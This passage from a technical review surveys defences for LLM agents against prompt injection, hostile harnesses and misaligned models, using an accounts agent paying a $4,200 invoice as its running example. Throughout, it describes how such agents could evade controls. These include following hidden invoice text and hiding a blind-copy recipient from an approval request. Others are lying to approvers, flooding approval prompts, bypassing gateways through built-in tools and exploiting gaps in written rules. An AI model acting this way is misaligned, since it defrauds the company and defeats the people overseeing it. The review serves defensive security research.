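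Metere therefore adds a group of coordinators on other machines. They keep a shared record of which parts of a job may run. Each parallel process has a supervisor, which regularly sends the coordinators signed messages and receives a short-lived permission, called a lease, in return. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out, and kills the process if the coordinators expel it.

No single coordinator can grant a lease. With n coordinators, a decision needs q signatures, where:

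q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

With four coordinators, q is 3. Any two groups of three share at least 2q − n = 2 coordinators, so if only one of the four is compromised, at least one shared coordinator is honest. An honest coordinator signs only one final version of each entry, so the compromised one cannot get two conflicting versions approved. If too few coordinators are available, leases expire and the work stops.

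The hardware evidence comes from a device attached to each machine, which holds the key for signing these messages and reports whether anyone has tampered with the device. An adversary who takes over the machine cannot copy the key and impersonate the machine from elsewhere. The device's report is narrower than an enclave's attestation because it covers the device's own condition and not all the software around it. The device also signs on request, so an adversary with full control of the machine might get signatures for as long as the device stays connected, unless something else limits who can request them.

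Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the device, and ran the main tests on a single computer with one device attached. When the device was removed, the supervisors killed all 16 processes, the first within 293 milliseconds. Twelve staged attacks, some using genuine keys, also ended with the work stopped or the attack refused. Supervision added about three seconds to a job's start-up and had no measurable effect on its main computation.

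A lease limits who may act, but does not check whether the work is right. It also has to be enforced where the action takes effect. Metere's threat model excludes jobs that reach the scheduler other than through the agent's command tool, and leaves those to other controls in the product. The accounts agent has a simpler form of the same problem. If the bank accepts the company's credential alone, an adversary on the host can pay himself directly even after the agent's lease has expired.

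The second paper, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), still observes the agent on the host but judges its behaviour elsewhere. Its system is also called AEGIS but is unrelated to the router. On each machine, a collector records the files the agent opens, the programs it runs and the addresses it contacts. Once a second, the collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which checks it against what the agent's task allows and can have the scheduler suspend or end the job.

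This protects the verifier from an agent that has followed a planted instruction but has no special privileges on the machine. It does not protect against a hostile host, and Li and colleagues assume that the operating system kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. A hostile kernel could send the collector false data about the agent's behaviour, and the collector would sign it. In this paper, "attestation" means signed reports of behaviour without hardware evidence.

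The system also checks actions only after they happen. It detected all four kinds of attack in every trial, but took a median of about half a second, by which time the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That may be a small loss from a large scientific dataset, but it is enough to hold many passwords or keys. A payment could also be on its way to the bank within half a second.

The table below compares the placements for the accounts agent. Its entries are inferred from the designs, assuming that the settings file is protected and the shell is confined.

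| Guarantee | Ordinary router, hostile operator | Attested router, hostile operator | Hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an account off the supplier list | holds | holds | fails |
| Every reply the harness acts on comes from the chosen model | fails | holds if the provider is honest | fails |
| The adversary cannot read what the agent sends to the model | fails | holds, apart from size and timing | fails |

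The first guarantee can still hold on a hostile host if the bank keeps its own list of approved payees that nothing on the host can change.

### What attestation cannot show

The company might try to solve the host problem by running the whole harness in an enclave. The operating system then couldn't read the credential from the harness's memory or change the check at step 4. If the bank's interface released the credential only to an enclave with the right measurement, a modified harness would never receive it.

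But an attestation, as Xie and colleagues put it, "proves code identity, not benignity". A harness with a flaw in its payment check produces the same valid measurement every time it runs. Someone has to have read the source and found it sound, which is why the router's enclave is so small, with a trusted relay of 851 lines. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in copies of the relay and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but a full harness, with its tools, parsers and extensions, would be far harder to review.

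The measurement also leaves out whatever the harness loads later. If the supplier list is a file on the host's disk, the enclave can require a signature on it. The host could still bring back a supplier the company has removed by restoring an old, genuine copy of the list, as the adversary in *ElephantAgent* does with a project file. The router avoids this by keeping nothing between requests. An accounts agent has to keep a record of whom it may pay, so it would need a way to detect old copies, such as a version counter that the host cannot turn back.

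Attestation also doesn't make a model resist planted instructions. A provider could prove that it was running the exact weights the company chose, and the model might still follow the white text on the invoice. Xie and colleagues' threat model excludes models that produce malicious tool calls. Their router would carry the invoice to the model with the hidden line intact, and return the resulting payment request unchanged.

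## Guarantees that survive a hostile harness

A guarantee survives a hostile harness only if the harness cannot read or write anything the guarantee depends on. The designer therefore has to move the credential, the check that decides whether to allow a request, and the protected data into other programs, and limit the harness to sending those programs requests.

Only some guarantees can survive a hostile harness. A separate program can refuse payments to accounts that aren't on the supplier list, but it can't ensure that every supplier gets paid by Friday, because a hostile harness can just do nothing. The harness can also show the employee a false report of what it paid.

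### Two adversaries and two kinds of harm

*SecureClaw* describes such a design, with proofs and tests, and happens to use an invoice for about $4,200 as its own example. It considers both prompt injection and an adversary who controls the whole runtime, which in this paper means the model and the software that plans and calls tools. That adversary can invent requests, change a recipient after approval, reuse old approvals, mix up users' sessions and guess the names of stored data. This is a hostile harness, and the design relies on four parts outside it:

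- The gateway handles every read of sensitive data and puts every proposed action into a standard form.
- The data store keeps the protected data.
- The policy engine decides whether the company's rules allow a request.
- The executor is the only component that can call an interface with outside effects, such as the bank's.

None of the four relies on a language model for a security decision.

A hostile harness can do harm by acting or by reading, and each needs its own defence. If the harness has already read a ledger, refusing a payment won't stop it from copying the ledger into a log or a message to another agent. Hiding the ledger won't stop a payment either. SecureClaw therefore sends reads through the gateway and actions through the executor.

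### The read path

When the agent opens the invoice, the gateway puts the document in the data store. The gateway then gives the harness a reference ID, such as INV_42, and a short summary with the supplier, amount and due date. The harness can save the ID in memory or pass it to a later tool call, but only the trusted parts can exchange it for the invoice. The store also records who may use the ID, in which session, until when, for which version of the document and for which destinations.

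A hostile harness might try to guess the IDs of documents it has never requested. For a version of the design without summaries, the paper proves that guessing gives the adversary an advantage of at most:

min(1, qN / 2^κ) + ε

- q is the number of guesses.
- N is the number of valid IDs in circulation.
- κ is the length of an ID in bits, at least 128.
- ε measures how far the generated IDs fall short of true randomness.

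If a million IDs are valid and the adversary makes 10¹⁵ guesses, the first term is 10²¹ / 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 32-bit IDs, about one guess in 4,300 would succeed. The bound also assumes that a wrong guess produces only a refusal, with no hint about how close it came.

The summaries leak much more, by design, because the model needs information to plan with. The gateway produces them using fixed rules. It keeps up to eight fields or items from each group and cuts each text field at 512 characters. It also replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and removes certain tags and markers that it treats as suspicious.

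To measure the leak, the researchers compared the summaries of 122 pairs of inputs, each pair differing in one sensitive place. The summaries differed in 35 pairs, so an adversary could tell which input the gateway had read. Swapping one email address or bank account for another never changed the summary, but changing free text within the first 512 characters always did, as did changing a trading partner's name written in plain text. A hostile accounts harness would therefore probably learn whom the company pays and how much, but not the payees' account numbers.

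Over several reads, the adversary's ability to tell two sets of secrets apart is at most the sum of the total variation distances between their summaries, plus twice the guessing term. The average of 0.287 over the 122 pairs does not bound the leak for any particular company, because an agent that mostly reads free text will release something on nearly every read.

### The write path

A payment goes through these steps:

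1. The harness proposes an action and its inputs, which may include reference IDs.
2. The gateway adds the user, the session and any other details that determine the effect. It then writes out the complete request in a fixed format, called Canon(request), so that the same request always produces the same bytes.
3. The gateway computes a digest, h = HMAC(k, Canon(request)). An HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key, here k, which the harness does not have. Any change to the request produces a different digest.
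4. The policy engine returns a decision tied to h and authenticated with a separate key.
5. The executor computes h again from the request it has received. It checks that the approval is genuine, recent, unused and tied to the same h, and that a person has confirmed the request if the policy requires it.
6. If every check passes, the executor fetches the stored data and calls the bank. Otherwise nothing happens.

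Suppose a hostile harness gets approval to pay the supplier and then swaps in another account number. The executor computes a digest that doesn't match the approved one and rejects the payment.

Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. The adversary controls the harness and may request as many approvals as it likes. It wins if the executor accepts a request that the policy engine never approved, a request that differs from the approved one, or an approval that somebody has already used. Then:

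Pr[the adversary wins] ≤ Adv_MAC + ε_bind(q)

Adv_MAC is the probability of forging the authentication on an approval. The other term, ε_bind(q), is the probability that two different requests among q have the same digest. For a 256-bit digest, the usual estimate is q² / 2²⁵⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for a trillion requests. The proof shows that if neither event occurs, the executor can accept only a request the policy engine approved, and only once per approval.

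Neither number is worth worrying about. The risk is in the premises, which the bound does not measure:

- The four trusted parts are honest.
- The gateway and executor write requests in the same way, and requests with the same written form have the same effect.
- The request includes every detail that can change the effect.
- Any confirmation by a person applies to one exact request.
- The executor rejects expired approvals, and the machines' clocks roughly agree.
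- The record of used approvals survives a crash, and two simultaneous attempts cannot both use one approval.
- Every route to an outside effect passes through the executor.

Leaving out a detail can break the guarantee. If the request names an invoice but not its version, an adversary can get approval for one version and then have the executor send a later one.

Christodorescu and colleagues doubted that anyone could state a suitable security assumption for a provable defence of agents. SecureClaw relies on an ordinary cryptographic assumption and complete mediation, and assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. The resulting guarantee is narrower. The theorem shows that the policy engine approved the request, but an approved payment may still be a mistake.

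### How the design performed

In the main tests, the agent used gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0. AgentLeak, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, counts a leak if sensitive data appears in the final answer, in a message between agents or in shared memory.

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Failures without a defence | Failures with SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 | 31.5% | 4 (0.64%) |
| ASB | 2,000 | 91.7% | 0 |
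| AgentLeak | 496 | 94.0% | 16 (3.2%) |

Of the 16 AgentLeak cases, 15 leaked in the final answer, one in a message between agents and none in shared memory. No attack on ASB succeeded against Faramesh either, a competing system that checks actions but leaves data in the runtime. On AgentLeak, however, data leaked in 94.0% of cases with Faramesh, the same rate as with no defence. This supports the claim that controlling actions and hiding data are separate jobs.

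A smaller experiment removed each mechanism in turn, using 24 attacked cases per configuration:

| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without the executor's checks | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without reference IDs | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Without either | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The reference IDs therefore prevented the internal leaks. There are too few cases to draw conclusions from the difference between five leaks and six, or between two and one.

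With the defence in place, changing the model made little difference on ASB. Four further models also had no successful attacks in 2,000 cases each. When three of them were tested without the defence, attacks succeeded in 49.8%, 64.6% and 85.4% of cases.

These benchmarks all test the weaker adversary, since the harness ran its own code and only the model was under attack. To test against a hostile harness, the researchers attacked the write path directly. They altered approvals, changed recipients and message channels, moved approvals between users and sessions, and replayed old ones. The executor denied all 25 attacks and allowed all four legitimate requests included as controls.

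A separate payment test included four attacks: raising a payment from $100 to $10,000, redirecting it, forging an approval and replaying an earlier payment. The executor blocked all four and let the legitimate payment through. With its checks off, all five went through. The defence's developers also chose these attacks, so the tests show that the code works as intended but are weaker evidence that it would stop attacks they had not considered.

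### When a trusted part is hostile

The paper also describes what fails if the adversary controls one of the trusted parts. The table includes an optional variant that splits the policy engine into two evaluators so that neither alone can learn a request's content.

| Part the adversary controls | Only approved requests take effect | Protected data stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and model | holds | holds, apart from what summaries and permitted actions release |
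| Gateway | doubtful, because the gateway writes the request that the policy engine approves | fails |
| Data store | doubtful if the adversary can also swap documents or alter their records | fails |
| Policy engine | fails if the engine approves forbidden requests | fails for whatever the engine receives |
| One of two evaluators | no longer guaranteed | no longer guaranteed for the requests it evaluates |
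| Both evaluators | fails | fails for the requests they evaluate |
| Executor | fails completely | may fail for data the executor fetches |

Splitting the policy engine between two evaluators improves privacy but doesn't make approvals safer. A malicious evaluator can submit a wrong result with valid authentication even if the other is honest, so the split adds another component that must be trusted to prevent bad payments.

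For the supplier-list guarantee, T(G) now contains the gateway, policy engine, executor and data store, their keys, the supplier list, the bank's interface and the machines all of these run on. It no longer contains the harness, its settings or the files it loads. In the tests, the trusted parts ran on one workstation. A company that ran the trusted parts and the harness on the same machine would lose every guarantee in the table to an adversary who took over that machine.

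### Where else the authority can sit

SecureClaw's policy engine applies general rules to each request. Two other designs also keep the decision away from the agent, but base it on who is asking or on a list of actions a person has approved.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Users sign each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use random number. By default, the gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. When the harness requests a tool call, it has to name the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the policy of the user who signed it. An email that claims to come from the finance director therefore carries no authority. The gateway can also hold the credentials for outside services and attach them only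 to calls it has allowed.

The signature covers the message but not the tool call. After an employee signs "deal with today's invoices", a hostile harness can cite that message to request any payment the employee's policy permits. Kodathala acknowledges the equivalent weakness for prompt injection. When planted instructions run under the user's own authority, only the limits on arguments and call rates restrain them. The signing key must also stay off the agent's machine, or an adversary there could sign messages as the user.

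Identity matters when the attacker is someone other than the owner. Kodathala reconstructed nine cases from a published study of agent incidents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only call arguments blocked four. The other five were impersonations in which the attacker asked for something the owner could legitimately do.

*AID-Guard* grants narrower authority. The user reviews and signs a manifest, a closed list of actions that fixes details such as recipients, attachments and sending accounts. A database called the authority store records how often each action may happen. For each action, it reserves a use and issues a single-use token. A separate program holds the provider's credential and claims the token. Immediately before sending the request, it checks the exact request and, where the approval depends on it, the provider's current state.

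This also handles lost replies. Suppose the bank pays the $4,200 but its reply never arrives. If the harness tries again, the supplier may get $8,400. SecureClaw's theorem shows that nobody can use one approval twice, but a hostile harness can ask for a second approval of the same payment, and the policy determines whether it gets one. AID-Guard keeps the original use reserved until somebody establishes what happened. It releases or replaces the request only after evidence that the first request had no effect, and only if the provider will reject that first request if it arrives late.

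AID-Guard needs the payment provider to guarantee that a cancelled payment cannot be confirmed later. In 30 trials with the test mode of Stripe, a payments company, the researchers cancelled a payment and then tried to confirm it. Stripe rejected the late attempt every time, and one replacement went through. If a provider cannot guarantee this, AID-Guard leaves the payment unresolved and does not retry.

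The strongest test of AID-Guard against a hostile agent used no model. It submitted 44 attack sequences directly, as an adversary in full control of the agent could. All 44 caused harm without protection. AID-Guard blocked every one and allowed the 44 legitimate requests matched to them. But the prototype trusts its host and keeps the authority store there, so this result does not extend to an adversary who controls that machine.

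| Design | Where the authority is | What it permits | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | policy engine and executor outside the runtime | one exact request that satisfies general rules | a hostile gateway, policy engine or executor; a route around the executor; protected data that nobody has marked |
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | gateway on a separate host | calls within the policy of the user who signed the latest message | a hostile gateway host; stolen user keys; built-in tools left enabled; harmful sequences of permitted calls |
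| *AID-Guard* | signed manifest, authority store and the program holding the credential | listed actions, up to a fixed number of uses | a hostile host, gateway, store or credential holder; a stolen manifest-signing key; an undeclared route |

An accounts department could use a signed manifest for a fixed monthly payment run and general rules for invoices whose amounts nobody can list in advance.

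### The model as the adversary

A hostile harness can forge any reply the model might give, so a guarantee that survives a hostile harness normally survives a hostile model too. The exception is when a trusted component depends on the model. For example, if the company uses the same model to write the payment policy or review the executor's code, a hostile model can affect components that a hostile harness could not.

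*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the adversary. It assumes that either an attacker controls the model completely or the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The model can plan over many steps and knows every permitted action, the checking method and all the safety rules, but it cannot bypass or alter the checker. The code between the model and the outside world must therefore be trustworthy, so this threat model differs from one with a hostile harness.

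In this design, the model states each action as a structured request. Ordinary code translates the request into logical statements. A solver then checks whether the request, the recorded state of the system and the safety rules can all be true together, and the action does not run if they cannot.

Let Φ be the set of safety rules, s₀ the starting state and s₁ to sₙ the states after each step. The theorem is:

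If s₀ satisfies Φ, then every sₖ from s₁ to sₙ satisfies Φ.

The proof goes one step at a time. A refused action leaves the state as it was, and an allowed action leads to a state that satisfies the rules. Suppose a rule limits the day's payments to $5,000. After the $4,200 invoice, the checker refuses another payment of $900, however the model justifies it, because the recorded state includes the running total. For the same reason, splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the limit.

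The theorem has two main assumptions. The rules and the recorded state must be out of the model's reach, which is the usual requirement for a reference monitor. The structured request must also capture all the action's effects, including side effects, which is much harder to ensure. The solver accepts a request if it can find values for any unspecified details that satisfy the rules. For example, if a request to pay in euros doesn't specify the exchange rate, the solver could choose a rate that keeps the total under $5,000 while the bank applies a different one.

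The guarantee also covers only written rules, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the rules limit the total of daily payments but not who receives them, the model can send $5,000 a day to an attacker without violating anything. A capable adversary that has read the rules will look for such gaps. Wu and colleagues consider the method better suited to protecting a short list of non-negotiable rights than to enforcing broad commercial constraints.

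### What the separation costs

These designs make agents less useful. Without attacks, SecureClaw completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 68 for the undefended agent. In the same paper, an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29. With AID-Guard's strictest manifests, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 tasks, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Those manifests came from the benchmark's reference solutions. A real user would have to write one without knowing the solution, and might do worse.

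Part of this loss comes from how strict the permissions are. In a separate run, AID-Guard manifests that allowed some variation in arguments and up to three uses raised DeepSeek's result from 12 tasks to 22 and Qwen's from 17 to 26. None of the 864 attack episodes in that run caused an unsafe effect. Better refusals also help. SecureClaw answers a refused action with a fixed message that suggests a safe next step, such as saving a draft. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, this raised task completion from 70% to 86%.

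Some of the legitimate tasks a gateway blocks are ones a company would want blocked. In Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, completion without attacks fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An accounts department may well prefer that someone in finance approve new payees. The test otherwise gives little support for the gateway. Neither model let an attack succeed even without a defence, so the gateway lowered completion without improving the attack success rate, although it did block seven calls that served the attacker.

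The extra time varies widely. SecureClaw's policy check took about 15 milliseconds, or 149 milliseconds with two evaluators. AID-Guard's median time per action rose from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. Its researchers attribute the increase mainly to repeated checks and disk writes in an unoptimised prototype. Neither delay would matter much for an agent handling invoices.

### Objections to moving the checks outside

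*SafeHarness* objects that outside checks have too little context, and puts its defences inside the harness, where they have access to each stage of the agent's work. An outside gateway that receives a payment request, for example, may have no record of which email prompted it. This is a good reason to add inside checks against prompt injection, but when the harness is hostile, the outside check alone must be enough for the guarantee. It can gather some context, as SecureClaw's gateway does when it adds the authenticated user and session.

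A more practical problem is that the agent may be able to act without going through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that kept their own shell, file and web tools. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. Nobody had attacked the gateway, and its decision log would have shown nothing wrong. AID-Guard requires a list of every credential, address and process that can cause a protected effect. Its prototype checked all 39 items on its own list, but it cannot discover a route missing from that list.

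Disabling the duplicate tools helps, and Kodathala provides a program that checks for them. But a hostile harness can bring its own tools, so it is more effective to keep every credential on the gateway and block any network connection from the agent's machine that doesn't go through it. A shell left enabled by mistake then has no bank credential and can't connect directly to the bank.

Hiding protected data depends on someone marking it as protected. *SecureClaw* tested this by leaving random fields unmarked, and counted the attacked cases in which a protected value leaked:

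| Protected fields missed | Attacked cases with a leak, out of 496 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 |
| 5% | 44 |
| 10% | 65 |
| 20% | 85 |

A detector that read field names and privacy instructions found 99.2% of the protected fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. Marking extra fields is safer. When the researchers also marked up to 20% of the harmless fields, no protected values leaked, and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. A simpler method that used only the data's structure also leaked no protected values in 996 tasks, and the agent completed 85.9% of them. These results favour protecting whole categories of record by default in an accounts department.

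Separation cannot prevent a wrong action that the policy allows. All four successful attacks on SecureClaw in AgentDojo were of this kind. In three, the policy permitted the action, but either the attacker had chosen the recipient or other party, or the request lacked necessary context. In the fourth, the agent changed the wrong object. A hostile accounts harness could likewise overpay a listed supplier by $700.

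Tighter policies can prevent some of these errors. For example, the policy engine could require each payment to match an open purchase order. This would catch the extra $700 as long as the harness cannot create or edit purchase orders. If no rule can determine the right amount, the policy can require a person to confirm that exact request.

The company can also check the result without relying on the agent. Metere, writing about agents that run scientific computations, advises sites to recompute results from the code's own output instead of accepting the agent's report. For the accounts agent, the company would compare the bank's statement with the original invoices, using a program and a login that the harness cannot touch. This would reveal the extra $700 after the money had left, as well as any payment that the harness had reported but never made.

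## Human approval when the agent may be hostile

When no rule can settle whether a payment is right, a company can have a person confirm it. The accounts agent might stop before each payment and ask the employee, "Pay $4,200 to this supplier?" *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey cited by Kodathala and colleagues, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running.

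Approval of a payment is meaningful only if the request for approval was accurate, the employee was the one who answered it, and the payment sent is the one described in the request. Each of these conditions can fail. In an incident that Kodathala and colleagues retell, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both times, the stranger who had requested the reset confirmed it in the same conversation.

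### Two conditions, borrowed from banking

Kodathala and colleagues propose that a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. Both requirements come from the security of ordinary payments. If a customer types a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page, the code gives no protection against that phisher. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment providers to ensure that a breach of one authentication element does not compromise the others, that the payer is aware of the amount and the payee, and that changing either one invalidates the authentication code.

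The researchers break the criterion down into seven properties. The right-hand column applies them to the accounts agent.

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, draw over or replay the approval | the agent answers its own question |
| Effect binding | the action that runs has the same digest as the approved one | an approved payment goes to another account |
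| Freshness and single use | an approval expires and works once | the supplier gets $4,200 twice |
| Trusted rendering | trusted code builds the displayed request from the action itself, apart from a marked box for the agent's explanation | the employee reads a false description |
| Non-repudiation | anyone with the user's public key can verify what the user's device signed | nobody can show an auditor who approved the payment |
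| Scope integrity | a standing permission covers only actions within its signed limits | "allow similar" extends to a new account |
| Flood resistance | limits on requests stop an agent from winning by volume | the agent asks until somebody taps "yes" |

How much a confirmation step protects depends on where the question is written and answered. The comparison below is inferred from the designs. "Protects" assumes that the person reads the question and that the action cannot bypass the confirmation step.

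| Confirmation step | Adversary controls only the model's output | Hostile harness | Hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the question and a person replies in the chat | weak, because the question may be false | no protection | no protection |
| The harness writes the question from the tool call | protects | no protection | no protection |
| A separate program on the same machine writes the question and holds the credential | protects | protects if the harness cannot alter the program or its display | no protection |
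| A gateway on another machine writes the question and a phone answers it | protects | protects | protects |

A malicious invoice, a hostile router and a hostile model all belong in the first of the three adversary columns, because each can control at most what the model appears to propose. An extension also belongs there if it runs as a confined program, but it belongs under "hostile harness" if it shares the harness's process. An adversary who can write to the settings might turn off the approval prompt.

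### The blind copy

One of the paper's attacks shows why it matters who writes the approval request. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds the attacker's address as a blind copy, then leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email.

The researchers tested 15 language models from nine vendors as automated approvers of this request. Each model could also see the user's original instruction. All 15 approved the request based on the agent's description. They then saw a card that trusted code had built from the tool call, with both recipients in the title and the agent's description in a box marked untrusted, and all 15 refused.

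Calling the first result carelessness would be unfair, because the description omitted the only thing an approver could have objected to. In the larger test set, one harmful request and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart.

Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from cards. With cards, they did worst on plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but still caught 88% of them. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when working from cards and none when working from descriptions. In most of those refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those cases, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

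Kodathala and colleagues both built the card and wrote the attacks, so the 98% figure may overstate how well the design works. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because a person or a model can't object to a recipient who isn't shown.

Binding an approval to a payee does not ensure that the person approving knows who the payee is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties an approval to the payee's identifier, and it rejected every binding attack the researchers ran. But its sample card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same to the person approving.

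### What ten runtimes do with an approval

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, mostly libraries for building a harness. They tested nine with a stub in place of the language model, so that the model's behaviour could not affect the results. They reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code. CrewAI and AutoGen each had two approval mechanisms, so the audit has twelve entries.

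For binding, they asked who could change an action between approval and execution. They distinguished three levels of capability:

- Level 1: the approver edits the arguments. This is a legitimate use of the approval step, so it does not count against the runtime.
- Level 2: someone who can call the documented function for resuming a paused run changes the arguments.
- Level 3: someone who can write to the runtime's stored state, such as its session database, changes the arguments.

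A runtime passed if it resisted levels 2 and 3, and got a partial result if it resisted only level 2. It failed if a level 2 attacker could change the action. The researchers could measure this for eight mechanisms:

| Result | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval function, MCP Python SDK |
| Partial | 1 | Google ADK |
| Fail | 4 | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's pre-call hook |

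When a run resumes, LangGraph and Agno use whatever arguments are in the saved state, so anyone who can change that state can get one payment approved and a different one sent. An earlier report listed this flaw in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, but the researchers reproduced it in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested. CrewAI has a milder flaw that lets a later hook change arguments an earlier hook approved.

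None of the seven mechanisms in which flooding could be measured limited the number of pending approvals. In five runtimes, a single model turn raised 20 approval requests at once. Rolling back the saved state and resuming also made five runtimes carry out an approved action twice.

A system can pass the check for binding and still ask the human a useless question. The MCP SDK keeps the arguments on the tool server, where the resuming party can't alter them, but the server also writes the question. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical confirmation requests, and both payments went through after "accept".

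The audit table also marks almost every runtime as failing agent independence. This result follows from the threat model rather than from an experiment. The threat model gives the adversary the agent's whole process, and in these libraries the approval code is a function inside that process, so the adversary can call the function, replace it or set its answer to "yes". The researchers therefore left this failure out of their counts. The same function may be adequate against an adversary who controls only an invoice the agent reads.

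The audit covers what each library provides by default, and a careful developer can add some of the missing protections. It does not include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The researchers wrote test procedures for these three tools but did not run them.

### An approval gateway

The same researchers built a reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), to have something that meets the criterion. A payment that needs approval goes through these steps:

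1. The harness sends a tool call to a gateway on another machine. It may attach an explanation.
2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form and computes its digest, h. Its policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval.
3. If the call requires approval, the gateway stores it and gives the harness an approval ID and nothing else.
4. The user opens the approval page on a phone, directly from the gateway. The page shows a card built from the stored call.
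5. The user approves with a passkey, a signing key held by the phone. The phone signs a challenge c that commits to the digest.
6. The gateway verifies the signature. When the harness comes back with the ID, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

Leaving out a fixed label, the challenge is:

c = H(h, id, n, g)

H is the hash function SHA-256, id is the approval ID, and n is a random number used once. If the user also ticks "allow similar", g is the digest of that standing permission; otherwise g is empty. The gateway encodes the fields so that different sets of values cannot produce the same bytes.

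As in SecureClaw, a hostile harness that returns with a different account number gets an error because the digest no longer matches. Kodathala and colleagues credit the binding idea to earlier designs and claim no new cryptography. They put more of their own work into the card, which lists every recipient in the title, puts values in quotation marks with their types, and exposes hidden characters. In one attack, the agent placed a command that downloads and runs code after 3,000 blank characters, where a reader would probably never scroll. The card replaces the blanks with a count and flags the command.

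When an approval named only a run or a session, scripted attacks that swapped the arguments after approval or replayed a used approval succeeded every time. The same attacks never succeeded against ASU, as expected from its design. These tests depend less on assumptions about people than the rest of the evaluation does.

### What the proofs assume

The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol over any number of sessions. The adversary chooses every tool call and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. The central result is that if a call runs under an approval, the user approved that same call beforehand. This result depends on three assumptions, which the researchers removed one at a time to see what would fail.

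| Hypothesis | Attack that returns when it is dropped | What Tamarin can still prove |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the person decides from the trusted part of the card | the agent's explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, the call pays 500 to the attacker, and the person believes the explanation | the phone signed the real call, and the approval works only once |
| H2: only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey | the agent registers its own passkey first and approves its own calls | each approval works only once |
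| H3: the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | the page shows one card while the phone signs the challenge for another | the phone signed the call that runs, and the approval works only once |

The second hypothesis depends on procedure, and ASU supports it by requiring a one-time enrolment token delivered outside the agent's reach. The third hypothesis is needed because a phone signs a passkey challenge without displaying what the challenge commits to. The gateway's page therefore belongs in T(G), along with the gateway and the phone.

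The person does too, because the first hypothesis is that someone reads the card, and a proof can't guarantee that.

Tamarin returned the expected result for all 53 statements the researchers gave it. They expected some of these statements to be false, such as those about weaker designs, so not all 53 results are security guarantees.

### The second device and the flood

Kodathala and colleagues tested a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature, to find out what the phone contributes. It did as well as ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The three differences came from the "allow similar" option, which the phone-free version lacked.

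The second device therefore added nothing measurable, but the experiments could hardly have shown a benefit because they compromised the agent and left the machine's display trustworthy. A phone matters when the host is hostile, a case that the threat model includes but the experiments did not test. The argument for the phone is the one given in the comparison of confirmation steps above, plus a signature that an auditor can check.

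Flooding, in which an agent keeps sending harmful requests until one is approved, is a more serious disappointment. Without limits, it always succeeded against the simulated approver. ASU allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. This is roughly what the approver's error rate would predict. It misses some changes to an email address one time in five, and an attacker with three chances at that rate succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The match is only approximate because the actual requests varied. Still, a limit that allows a few attempts can't help much when the approver is often wrong.

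The agent's explanation also misled some approvers. When the agent lied about its actions in AgentDojo, 54% of attacks got past an approver that read only the agent's description, and 3% got past one that compared the card with the task. A simulated approver that trusted the agent's words whenever they were visible still let through 54% with the card, but only 5% when the explanation was removed from it. The 15 language models were not misled by the explanation when they had the card. It is unclear whether a tired employee would act more like the simulated approver or the language models, so leaving the explanation out seems safer.

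Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers, not people, and assumed the rates at which those approvers miss things. Each scripted attack uses one technique, but a real adversary would try several. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a similar design for browser agents, also relies on a simulated approver. That approver is programmed to refuse any elevated-risk action when shown the trusted card, so the design's success against the attacks is largely a result of that programming.

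### Real people at the prompt

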